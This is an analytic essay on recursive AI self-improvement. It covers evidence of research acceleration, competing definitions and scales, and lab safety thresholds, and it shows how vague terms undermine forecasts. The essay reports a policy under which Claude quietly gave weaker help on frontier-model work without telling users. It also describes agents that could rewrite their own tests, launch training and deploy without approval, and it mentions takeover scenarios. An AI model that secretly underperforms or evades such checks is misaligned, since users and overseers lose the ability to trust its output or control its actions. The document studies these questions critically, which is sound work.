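If AI were greatly speeding up research in general, the public record of discoveries should start to show it. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) collected every series of dated discoveries METR could find and looked for a change in slope around January 2026.

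Security flaws showed the clearest change. OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, had 6 reported flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026, and AI found at least 18 of those. The number of flaws that attackers used grew much more slowly, so some of the newly found flaws may matter less. In mathematics, monthly submissions of combinatorics papers doubled between January and July, but more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. By August, AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists, which is weak evidence of acceleration, according to the study.

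The study found no clear acceleration in making algorithms more efficient, although this is the category closest to AI research. It covered seven series, including the NanoGPT speedrun, the chess program Stockfish and a commercial program for solving planning problems. Stockfish has gained around 50 rating points a year since 2013, and AI has contributed one small speed improvement to it. AI made five contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, but they accounted for a fairly small share of the progress.

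One of the seven series, the exponent of matrix multiplication, has since changed sharply. The exponent describes how fast the work grows as the matrices get larger. Six improvements after 2010 had lowered it by a total of 0.0024, to about 2.3713. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 2.25, as Andreas Maier (November 2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. That reduction was about fifty times as large as the previous six combined, so the study's finding of no acceleration in that series is out of date. However, the new exponent applies to very large matrices and doesn't by itself make training a model faster.

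The flat series for practical software are harder to dismiss. Labs may be keeping their best improvements secret, and people have probably spent far more on using AI to find security flaws than on using it to improve a chess program. Either explanation would be consistent with a large acceleration inside the labs, but the public record doesn't yet confirm that one has happened.

### A faster pace or a rising one

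Progress on benchmarks has probably sped up. Besides METR's figures, Anthropic notes that the length of the tasks AI can complete now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months before. Epoch AI found acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, mostly in programming and mathematics. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed none. Epoch AI dates the change to around the arrival of reasoning models, which people trained to work through a problem at length before answering. This new training method could have sped up progress without anyone handing research over to AI.

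Progress can also accelerate before a lab reaches level four, while people are still involved. In August 2026, no part of Anthropic's model development ran without people, yet its models were improving about twice as fast as before.

It is much less clear whether the acceleration feeds itself. A loop gain of only 0.47 would raise a lab's pace to 1.9 times what it was, by the formula for a loop that levels off, and the gain of roughly 0.6 implied by Cunningham and colleagues would raise it to 2.5 times. METR's whole result could therefore come from a loop that amplifies the work of people and chips and then levels off. A loop gain slightly above one could produce the same result in its first year, and so could a jump at Mythos followed by a milder speedup. METR's lowest figure, 1.1, would mean hardly any acceleration, though the other measures make that unlikely.

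If the gain is below one, Anthropic's pace should settle near its new level unless the company adds people and chips faster. If the gain is above one, the pace should keep rising from model to model without that extra help, until ideas become too hard to find. One year of scores is too short to show which is happening. Several forecasters have extrapolated from that year, which requires assuming whether the gain is above or below one.

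## Why the term stayed vague, and what depends on it

More data could show whether AI progress is leading to further AI progress, but people would still disagree about whether to call that recursive self-improvement (RSI). New definitions kept appearing in 2026. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), for example, defines RSI as a process in which an AI system helps to modify itself, keeps the changes, and uses the revised system for later work and further improvements. An agent that saves a note on how to run better experiments and follows it next time arguably meets that definition, but nothing yet meets Anthropic's, which requires an AI to build its successor without people.

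There are at least four possible reasons why no definition became standard. People named the idea before they could build anything like it, the words are ambiguous, researchers applied the label to their own fields' methods, and a flexible term is useful to companies and campaigners.

### Named before anyone could build it

Chen and colleagues point out that Good and Schmidhuber wrote about self-improving machines decades before any system could plausibly attempt self-improvement. In 2015 Yampolskiy still knew of no working example. Because there were no such systems to test, nobody had to decide what to measure. Good could predict an intelligence explosion without giving a rate, and Bostrom could write an equation for intelligence without giving a unit.

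The term came into use before there were real systems to study, which probably explains how the vagueness began, but not why it lasted. An idea can be exact before anyone builds it. Schmidhuber specified the Gödel machine down to the theorem it must prove, and there is still no full version. If the lack of real systems were the main problem, definitions should also have started to converge once researchers had systems to study, but they multiplied.

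### Three ambiguous words

The "self" might be a model's weights, an agent together with its harness, or a whole company. "Improvement" might mean doing better at ordinary tasks or doing better AI research. "Recursive" might mean only that the process repeats, or that each round makes the next one more productive. These options alone give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible meanings.

*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on reusable skills for embodied agents such as robots, notes that people who build software agents now use the term for loops that improve something outside a frozen model, such as its prompts, tools or memory. One of its examples is AIDE², which rewrote a research agent's code but left the model's weights unchanged, so it didn't change itself if the "self" means the weights.

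The word "improvement" is at least as vague. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, attributes many recent gains to a training method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes it more likely to produce the kind of text that led to correct answers. This works well for code and mathematics, but Salvaggio argues that these gains don't show that models are getting better at the other things they would need to improve themselves.

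He cites a study from the summer of 2026 that gave agents the research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large AI conference. The agents had to design an experiment, run it and evaluate the results, and the papers' human authors graded the agents' work. The agents could engineer the software for an experiment, but they didn't change course when an approach was obviously failing. Newer models may do better, but someone who counted coding as the improvement and someone who counted research judgement would have reached opposite conclusions about these agents.

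Because the term is ambiguous, the imaginary lab from earlier achieves RSI on one reading and not on another. Authors can deal with this by saying which meaning they intend. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* does so, and it calls a gain self-improvement only when a control shows what the gain is relative to. But new meanings have been appearing faster than authors define the old ones.

### What 1,250 papers call self-improvement

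Most of the new meanings come from research. In the main sample for Chen and colleagues' July 2026 survey, the number of papers per quarter grew from single digits in early 2024 to roughly 500 in the second quarter of 2026. Those papers describe models that self-refine, self-reward, self-play, self-distil and self-evolve. Chen and colleagues complain that these names hide very different ambitions. "Self-improving" can describe a model that rereads its draft and fixes a mistake but retains nothing for later tasks, or one that rewrites its own program and keeps the new version.

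They propose instead sorting the work by what the system improves and who validates the improvement. The table shows their answers to the first question.

| What the system improves | Examples | Papers | Share posted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its behaviour in use | Revising a draft, adding to a skill library | 393 | 74% |
| Its weights, through training | Learning from its own worked solutions | 340 | 69% |
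| Its evaluator | Building a better judge or verifier | 318 | 82% |
| AI research | Running experiments, discovering algorithms | 139 | 76% |
| None of these: theory, limits and safety | Work on whether self-improvement can continue | 60 | 57% |

Only 11% of the papers are about AI doing research, which is what AI companies usually mean by RSI. In nearly all the papers, people still audit the outcome. Chen and colleagues call most of this work "bounded self-refinement", because the system improves against a fixed standard. They reserve "open-ended RSI" for systems that also change the standard or the process by which they improve, and they found very little of it.

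The counts are approximate because one person classified the papers, and about one in seven of the 379 papers in a supplementary search were off topic. The total also depends on the search terms Chen and colleagues chose, so it measures how much work uses the language of self-improvement, not how many authors call their work recursive. A system that improves its outputs, then its evaluator, then its research method would fall into three of their categories, and the classification would not record that these were stages in the development of one system.

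Fields also reuse the full label, and the evidence for this is more direct. Robotics and computer vision each have their own RSI scales, with different requirements for the top level. ICLR, another large AI conference, hosted a 2026 workshop called "AI with Recursive Self-Improvement". By October there were enough claims of RSI that *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) examined the evidence behind them. This borrowing fits the timing much better than the early start does, because the number of meanings grew along with the number of papers.

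### Who gains from a flexible word

Companies also have reasons to like the term. *RSI Is the New AGI* says several started using it after Anthropic's essay in June, with OpenAI reporting "early signs" and Sakana AI launching an RSI Lab. It quotes the analyst Michael Spencer, who noticed that the latest huge seed rounds (the first money investors put into a start-up) had gone to companies working on this trend. Investors were interested before the essay. In January 2026, Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* cited a report that the entrepreneur Richard Socher was raising hundreds of millions of dollars for a self-improvement start-up at a valuation of about $4 billion.

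Salvaggio also draws attention to the timing of METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast. METR published it on 5 November, roughly two weeks before Anthropic was due to begin trading on the stock market at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. The timing is a reason to read the estimate carefully, but it is weak evidence of motive by itself, because Anthropic had been publishing similar claims for months.

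People who want AI development to slow down can also benefit from a loose term. If one word covers both today's coding agents and a runaway intelligence explosion, every new coding agent sounds like a step towards disaster. *RSI Is the New AGI* calls such fears "at best unrealistic and at worst self-serving". Its publisher, DeepLearning.AI, sells courses on AI, so it has a stake in the argument too.

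The best reply is that many people at the labs mean what they say. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, saw some marketing in Anthropic's essay but also "a lot of very sincere beliefs". *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) likewise describes people building AI who fear that progress will soon accelerate violently. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause while it prepared to sell shares. That would be an odd way to attract investors if the warning were only advertising. But Anthropic has only said it would pause if its rivals verifiably did the same, so the offer hasn't required it to give anything up.

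The term's vagueness seems to come mostly from ambiguous words that many fields adopted at once. Commercial interest has probably done more to spread the term than to make it vague. If it were the main cause of the vagueness, companies should prefer the loosest definition, because it lets them claim the most. OpenAI's "early signs" fit that prediction, but Anthropic uses about the strictest definition available and says it hasn't met it. Academics with no shares to sell have also produced many meanings, although a fashionable label can help them attract readers and grants.

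### Two systems on three scales

A scale of how far along a system is could avoid the argument over what counts as RSI, but the scales also differ from one another.

Anthropic describes five stages in its own work. People wrote the code themselves until 2023, then copied snippets from chatbots, then used coding agents that could edit whole files. In the fourth stage, where Anthropic places itself, agents run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the fifth, which it calls "closing the loop", agents would build and train models themselves.

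*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 paper by Duan and 34 colleagues, some of them at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, sets out a second scale. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) summarises its five levels. At Level 1, AI carries out upgrades that people designed. At Level 2, it finds its own weak spots and decides how to fix them. At Levels 3 and 4, it takes over decisions about what the model learns next and how it adapts after release. At Level 5, it can redesign the improvement process. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, Duan and colleagues are interested in RSI partly as a way to deal with the rising cost of developing AI.

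Duan and colleagues sorted 491 papers this way and put 75.4% at Levels 1 and 2, and 5.9%, or about 29 papers, at Level 5, the top of the scale. Anthropic knows of nothing at the top of its own scale. The results differ partly because Level 5 has two versions, which Lu (2026) explains in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*. A system reaches "structural" Level 5 if it changes its improvement mechanism and later versions inherit and reuse the change. "Effective" Level 5 also requires gains demonstrated with comparable budgets and an independent assessment. Han and colleagues separate their top two levels in much the same way.

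The Darwin Gödel Machine, whose coding agents rewrite their own harness, shows how much the scales can differ. The table compares it with the Claude agents that work at Anthropic, using a reasonable reading of each scale.

| System | Anthropic's stages | Duan and colleagues' levels | The four-level ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Stage 4 of 5, since its agents run code but train no models | Structural Level 5 of 5 | Level two of four, a search within limits that people set |
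| Claude agents at Anthropic | Stage 4 of 5 | Level 1 or 2 of 5, since people decide what the next model learns | Level three of four |

Duan and colleagues' scale puts the Darwin Gödel Machine well ahead of Claude's agents, while the ladder puts it behind them and Anthropic's stages don't distinguish between them. The rankings differ because the scale is based on which part of the process AI can change, while the ladder is based on how much of the work people have handed over. A small experiment can let AI change much of the process while taking over little of people's work. The Darwin Gödel Machine probably doesn't reach effective Level 5, because the benchmarks that measured its success also guided its search.

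Even at Level 5, people may set the objectives, protect the tests, control the computing power and veto releases, although the paper's title suggests there would be no human developers. A lab could therefore have a Level 5 system and still be at level three on the ladder. The Rundown AI is right that the label alone gives an incomplete picture of the risk.

### The companies' thresholds

The wording matters most where a company has promised to act once AI reaches a certain point. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, and OpenAI must then have strong security controls. A model reaches "Critical" if it is "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". OpenAI must then halt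 further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI (2026) said in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI counts a "superhuman research-scientist agent" as meeting the Critical definition. It also counts a model that causes a generation of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace before it could confirm that a model had met this second condition.

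This makes OpenAI's public use of the term confusing. By "early signs of recursive self-improvement", the company presumably meant the broader sense, in which AI helps with AI research, but a reader of both documents has to infer this. In the framework's sense, OpenAI would be announcing early signs of something that requires it to stop.

According to The Rundown AI, the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 sets its threshold at either replacing all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost or sharply accelerating development by automating research. Anthropic admits the threshold has been hard to apply. Its planned response includes security research and thorough logging of its internal AI development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1, sets a threshold at fully automating the work of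 a Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable total cost.

These lines sound alike, but the same lab could cross one and not another.

| What happens at a lab | OpenAI's Critical threshold | Anthropic's threshold | Google DeepMind's automation threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles the pace of progress, and people still lead every project | Not crossed, unless the agents count as superhuman scientists | Probably crossed | Not crossed |
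| AI replaces one AI research team at similar cost, but the lab's pace hardly changes | Crossed only if the agents count as superhuman scientists | Not crossed | Crossed |
| AI raises the pace to five times that of 2024 for several months, and people still work on every team | Crossed | Crossed | Not crossed |

The top row is closest to Anthropic's situation in late 2026. A company in that position might have to declare that it had crossed a threshold, or might still be far from crossing one, depending on whose policy it had adopted.

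The companies also judge for themselves whether they have crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the leadership can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post from May 2026, objects that nobody has defined "superhuman research-scientist" or the safeguards required to end a halt. It adds that in the documentation for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category that no outside group had evaluated. The post proposes that independent bodies decide when a company has crossed a threshold. That seems right, especially when the threshold depends on a word as vague as "superhuman".

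### A conclusion without enough evidence

A safety argument can depend heavily on whether it addresses automation or acceleration, as an outside review of Anthropic shows. In a February 2026 report, the company argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any of its less capable models, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. In a May review, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had overlooked the risk from AI that speeds up research without fully automating it, and had counted one missing answer in its staff survey as a "no".

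METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed that Anthropic's conclusion was probably true because it had other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

The distinction became more important with later models. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 again called the risk from automated AI research low, and noted that the model "remains well below" the company's human researchers and engineers. This is good evidence that Claude can't replace the staff, but much weaker evidence that it isn't accelerating their work, because an assistant can double a team's pace without matching any member of it.

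### The limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic has also restricted what its customers can do because of self-improvement. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published on 9 June, originally described hidden limits on Claude's help with developing frontier language models. The stated reason, quoted in Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know* (2026), was "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development". The affected requests included work on pretraining pipelines, systems that spread training over many chips, and AI chip design.

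Claude would still answer such requests, but less effectively, and it wouldn't tell the user. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling" and that critics worried it would hinder academic research. Two days after publishing the card, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*), but it did not drop them.

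Five days before it published the card, Anthropic had said in an essay that recursive self-improvement had not arrived. The essay is consistent with the limits, because it was about an AI that builds its successor alone, and the limits were a response to AI that speeds up its own development with people involved. Anthropic treated this weaker kind of self-improvement as enough to justify restricting customers, so its strict definition did not determine when it acted.

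Caution and self-interest are hard to separate here. Anthropic's terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, so the limits also helped enforce a commercial rule. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison quotes, argued that if Anthropic thinks self-improvement should slow down, it should stop its own staff from using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. That way, the lab at the frontier wouldn't get further ahead. Howard doesn't want a slowdown himself, but his argument is a fair test of the policy, and the policy fails it because the limits apply to outsiders.

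### Should anyone fix the definition?

The Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit that works on emerging security problems, has started a project to clarify where RSI begins, with an initial grant of $875,000. One reason it gave is that nobody has agreed which signals of self-improvement should trigger closer monitoring. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true RSI, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

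It makes sense to look at configurations because the same agent can be harmless in one and dangerous in another. An agent that speeds up training code and must pass tests it can't edit is doing ordinary engineering. If it can also rewrite the tests, start a training run and deploy the new model without approval, a lab should watch it much more closely. But a lab might keep every agent in a safe configuration and still double its pace of development, so a definition limited to "true" RSI would miss the kind of acceleration that METR warned about in May.

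There is also a case for leaving the term vague. Scientists often need a word before they know exactly what it refers to. Biologists used "gene" for decades before they knew what genes were made of, and a strict early definition could easily have been wrong. A definition of RSI written in 2003 might have required a program that proves theorems about its own code, which would have excluded nearly all the developments of 2026.

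Companies can also find ways around a fixed threshold. If the rule is that AI must not fully replace a research team, a lab can keep one person on each team only to approve the AI's work. If the rule concerns the time between generations of models, the lab has some freedom over what it calls a generation. OpenAI's example, the step from o1 to o3, will mean less as those models age.

These are good reasons not to force one definition on researchers, but they are weaker when a company has promised to halt. If the promise depends on a vague word, the company gets to decide what it promised, usually when stopping would be most expensive. Policies could leave out the term and list several things to measure instead. The Rundown AI suggests reporting how much research a system completes, how long it takes, what it costs, how much human help it needs, who checks the changes and who can block a release.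 A lab could still game any one of these measures, but gaming all of them would be harder. For example, a lab that kept one person on each team to click "approve" would stay below a threshold for full automation, but its faster progress would still appear in the figures.

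## How loose definitions make forecasts hard to test

Like the companies' promises, forecasts about recursive self-improvement (RSI) leave someone to decide afterwards what the words meant. A testable forecast needs a date, a probability, a resolution criterion (the observable fact that settles whether it came true) and someone who can observe that fact. "There is a 60% chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2027" has a date and a probability, but no resolution criterion and no one who can observe whether it was met.

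Forecasters often grade probabilities with the Brier score, which is (probability − outcome)². The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and a lower score is better.

The 60% forecast scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if a judge decides that it came true and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if not, where lower is better. Someone who knows nothing and answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25. So whether the forecaster does better than that person depends on the judge's definition.

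### One forecast, five meanings

| What "recursive self-improvement" means | Position in December 2026 | Score at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Broad: AI helps people make the next AI | Already true | 0.16 |
| Level three: agents do research under human direction | Already true | 0.16 |
| Strict: a system gets better at improving | Some evidence from small software experiments, none from a frontier lab | 0.16 if small experiments count; otherwise open |
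| Level four: AI builds its successor without people | Hasn't happened | 0.16 if it happens in time, 0.36 if not |
| Explosion: each gain makes the next one larger or faster | Progress is faster, but nobody knows whether it feeds itself | 0.16 if it happens in time, 0.36 if not |

Suppose a sceptic had put the chance at 10%. If the judge takes the term to mean level four, and level four doesn't arrive, the sceptic scores 0.01 and clearly wins. If the judge uses the broad meaning, the sceptic scores 0.81 and loses badly, although the events are the same.

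A fair judge would probably rule out the top two rows, since nobody who meant something already true would give it only 60%. But the 60% may itself include the forecaster's doubt about which meaning the judge will use. Suppose the forecaster gives level four a 30% chance and sees a 43% chance that the judge will accept the broad meaning. The chance of a "yes" is then 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.3, or about 60%. A reader would take this to mean that AI will probably build its own successor, which the forecaster thinks is unlikely.

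Even with a perfect definition, one result isn't enough to judge whether 60% was the right probability. A judge would need roughly 100 independent questions to distinguish a forecaster whose 60% predictions come true 60% of the time from one whose come true 70% of the time. The first AI to build its successor can appear only once, so forecasters need smaller questions that resolve sooner, and those need clear criteria too.

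### What forecasters have published

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, put the chance of AI research with no human involvement at 60% or more by the end of 2028, and at 30% for 2027. The dates and probabilities are clear, but his description of the event changes between passages. He describes a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor" near the start, and a frontier model that can train a successor by itself near the end. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a third version from three days later, in which a person tells the system, "Make a better version of yourself", and it does so completely autonomously.

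Only the third version requires the successor to be better. The first is very hard to refute, because if no lab has tried by the end of 2028, Clark could still say that some system could plausibly have done it. The version he gave Axios is the best of the three, since an observer could give a model that instruction and compare the two models.

Clark also says what it would mean if his forecast failed, which few forecasters do in advance. If automated research hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, he writes, the current approach to AI has some fundamental deficiency, and people will have to invent a way past it. But a 60% forecast doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because someone who says 60% should expect to be wrong four times in ten.

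The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, uses milestones with fuller definitions. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) predicts that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will "likely" arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. An SAR exists roughly when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best researchers without AI. The estimate comes from several methods. Extrapolating from the recent growth in models' research judgement gives the second half of 2027, while extrapolating from staff reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028.

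No company will face the choice in that definition, and a company that had passed the milestone might keep its researchers anyway. An outsider could approximate the choice with a contest between agents working alone and a strong team working without AI, using the same chips on the same research projects. The word "likely" is a bigger problem for scoring because it doesn't specify a probability. If SAR doesn't arrive in 2027, a forecaster who meant 51% gets a Brier score of 0.26, and one who meant 90% gets a worse score of 0.81.

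They also give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, will arrive before 2028. The range probably reflects differences among them, but it makes the forecast hard to score. If TED-AI doesn't arrive by then, a 35% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.12 and a 65% forecast gets 0.42, where lower is better. They describe TED-AI both as AI that can automate all white-collar work and as AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. An AI could meet the first description without meeting the second, because most office work doesn't require the best expert in the world.

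OpenAI's targets have dates but no probabilities, so nobody can score them as forecasts. The company judged for itself that it had built its research intern, and it will presumably also judge whether it has built the automated AI researcher it wants by March 2028. OpenAI could make the later target testable by publishing in advance a set of research projects that the system must complete and naming an outside group to grade them.

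The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 survey that asked when most members of the institute's own panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The definition requires a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 and, if they did, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on other questions, said 2047.

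A vote is easy to observe, so the question will resolve. But the result depends on what the panel believes, which may lag behind the technology. An expert who expects AGI in 2040 and thinks the panel will take five years to agree should answer 2045.

The same survey asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Forecasters could see within weeks that their estimates were probably too low, but they may wait decades to learn whether they were right about AGI.

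The forecasting site Metaculus hosts narrow questions of this kind. *Forecast AI 2027* (ChristianWilliams, 2025) announced a tournament there based on the *AI 2027* scenario. One question, from Metaculus (2025), is when an AI will score 1.5 or more on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, with between 8 and 32 hours to work. In 2025 the median forecast from 13 people was 31 March 2027, and the question stays open until the end of 2029.

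| Forecast | How an observer could settle it | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| Clark, AI research without people by the end of 2028 | Instruct a frontier model to build a better one, and test both | Three versions of the event |
| AI Futures Project, SAR in 2027 | Run agents alone against researchers without AI | "Likely" isn't a number |
| AI Futures Project, TED-AI before 2028 | Find common kinds of office work that AI still can't do | Two definitions and a wide range |
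| OpenAI, automated researcher by March 2028 | Compare it with projects published in advance | No probability, and OpenAI is the judge |
| Forecasting Research Institute, panel agrees AGI exists before 2100 | Ask the panel | Measures opinion |
| Metaculus, 1.5 on RE-Bench | Read the score | May have little to do with real research |

### Ways to avoid being wrong

A forecaster can change which level a prediction refers to after the fact. Someone who predicts that AI will build its successor can later point to how much code agents write, which is evidence about level three. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events that people might mean by AI "timelines", including a new capability, AI taking over AI research, the point of no return, a visible AI takeover and everyone's death. Some of these would be very hard to score, because people may not notice the point of no return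 as it passes and nobody would be alive to check a forecast of extinction.

Mowshowitz accepts that RSI won't start at a single moment, but still finds it useful to talk about a point where it has clearly begun in earnest. That seems right for discussion, though forecasters who want to score predictions of that point would have to agree beforehand on what they would observe when it is reached.

A prediction can contain two claims that need separate evidence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes the claim that AI will soon automate AI research from the claim that progress will then accelerate to superintelligence. He thinks METR's November assessment of Anthropic is strong evidence for the first and moderate evidence for the second. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the assessment provides no evidence on whether a superhuman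 AI researcher would quickly lead to AI that beats experts in every field, since that might require data from outside AI research. If someone gives the first step a 60% chance, and the second a 50% chance if the first happens, the whole prediction has a 30% chance. Stating all three probabilities lets a judge see which step failed.

A claim that there are "early signs" of something is almost impossible to refute. OpenAI used the phrase about RSI, and according to Axios, Anthropic said it was seeing signs of AI helping to speed up AI research. Both claims could be accurate, but even if nothing more happened for ten years, their defenders could still say that the signs were very early. At a CSET workshop in July 2025, participants interpreted the same use of AI in research in opposite ways, some as a step towards full automation and others as a "mundane extension" of existing tools. Anyone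 who reports an early sign should say what they expect to follow it, and by when.

Attaching conditions to a forecast is more defensible. Forecasting what AI can do is different from forecasting what governments will allow, so the AI Futures Project has good reason to assume no substantial slowdown. Its forecasters also want a pause, so they hope the condition fails. Forecasters usually void a forecast when its condition fails, but the project sets no threshold for "substantial". OpenAI's two-week pause in one kind of training in July surely wouldn't count, but a six-month delay at one company might.

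A forecaster can reduce this problem by also giving an unconditional probability. Suppose the forecaster gives SAR a 70% chance without a slowdown and a 5% chance with one, and gives a slowdown a 20% chance. The unconditional forecast is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 57%, and a judge can score it whether or not a slowdown happens.

Sometimes only a company has the evidence needed to test a forecast. According to Cotra, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing in early November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" its threshold of AI doubling the pace of progress. Cotra read METR's public report and Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already met it. A forecast that Anthropic would meet the threshold by that week would have been true by her reading and false by the company's.

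Some markets avoid this dispute by letting the company decide. Manifold's *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level* copies a Metaculus question about OpenAI's self-improvement threshold and resolves "as reported by OpenAI". Manifold's *When will a Google AI system achieve an "Autonomy level 1"* does the same for Google. These questions are much easier to settle, but traders are forecasting an announcement. The questions also depend on the company keeping its categories, and OpenAI's 2025 framework replaced the "Model Autonomy" category that its earlier version tracked. The answer options can be ambiguous too, since "Before H1 2027" could mean before that half-year starts or before it ends.

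### Sceptics can escape too

A sceptic who says that AI isn't really improving itself can ask for more after each result. Once AI writes most of a lab's code, the sceptic can ask for research, and then for original ideas once agents run experiments. In May, Clark himself said that AI couldn't yet invent radical new ideas, and that mathematics and computer science might be unusually well suited to AI, in which case successes there would prove little about other fields. Later that year AI produced a far faster method for multiplying very large matrices. A sceptic who had asked for a radical new idea could dismiss this result by citing Clark's reservation about those two fields.

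Sceptics are sometimes right to demand a better test. Models that solve coding tests may still lack the judgement to choose projects, for example, and learning this is a good reason to write a new one. But a sceptic who never names a result that would count is evading the question. Tadepalli does better, because he names the step he doubts, from superhuman AI research to expertise everywhere, and explains what might block it.

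Forecasters who expected little progress have also been wrong recently. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Those who overestimated it were mainly company leaders, and only slightly. Events they expected in six months mostly took six to 18 months. Todd says his own forecasts were also too slow. This record concerns general AI progress, so it doesn't show that RSI is near, but sceptics' predictions should be graded like everyone else's.

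Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* doubts Anthropic's prediction and risks being wrong by making a testable forecast of its own. It calls the prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 too imprecise, proposes a stricter version that could be proven true or false, and gives that version about a 6% chance. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, that forecast would score almost zero if the AI doesn't arrive by then and 0.88 if it does. The post also asks Anthropic to predict intermediate steps, so that people can check the company's reasoning sooner.

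The AI Futures Project has published predictions of the steps toward superintelligence and graded them. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, which they later revised to about 75%. Averaging by category gave 58–66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%. By either method, progress was slower than the scenario predicted, which readers couldn't have learned from a prediction of superintelligence alone.

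The group has since been wrong in the other direction. In August 2026, even its fastest model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. Lifland and colleagues take METR's assessment to imply a speedup of almost exactly 1.7 times, and say the model was wrong. But that conclusion depends on METR's central estimate. At METR's low figure of 1.3, if AI caused the same share of the increase, it would be speeding up progress by only about 1.2 times, and the model might have been right.

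### OpenAI's RSI Index

A regularly published measure could replace some of these arguments. One candidate is OpenAI's RSI Index. The Decoder reports that it combines tasks based on OpenAI's AI research, including debugging research systems, speeding up chip code and training recipes, running machine learning experiments and improving another model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%, with the smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, in between.

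These tasks are much closer to AI development than a general coding test. OpenAI also reported that Sol carried out the later stage of Luna's training from a fairly vague prompt. This is real model development, though Luna is a smaller sibling of Sol, not its successor.

OpenAI has published the scores and the kinds of task, but the test suite is internal, so outsiders can't run it on another company's model or check the grading. To interpret 57.9%, they would need to know how OpenAI weights the tasks, what its own researchers score, and how much help the model gets. They would also need OpenAI to use the same tasks for every model, or to retest older models whenever it changes the tasks.

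The name could also mislead people. The index measures how well a model does research tasks that people chose, not whether the model's work makes the next model better at research, which is the recursive part. So a score of 57.9% doesn't mean that Sol is 57.9% of the way to recursive self-improvement, and 100% wouldn't mean that Sol had reached it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol didn't reach even the lower of the company's two self-improvement thresholds.

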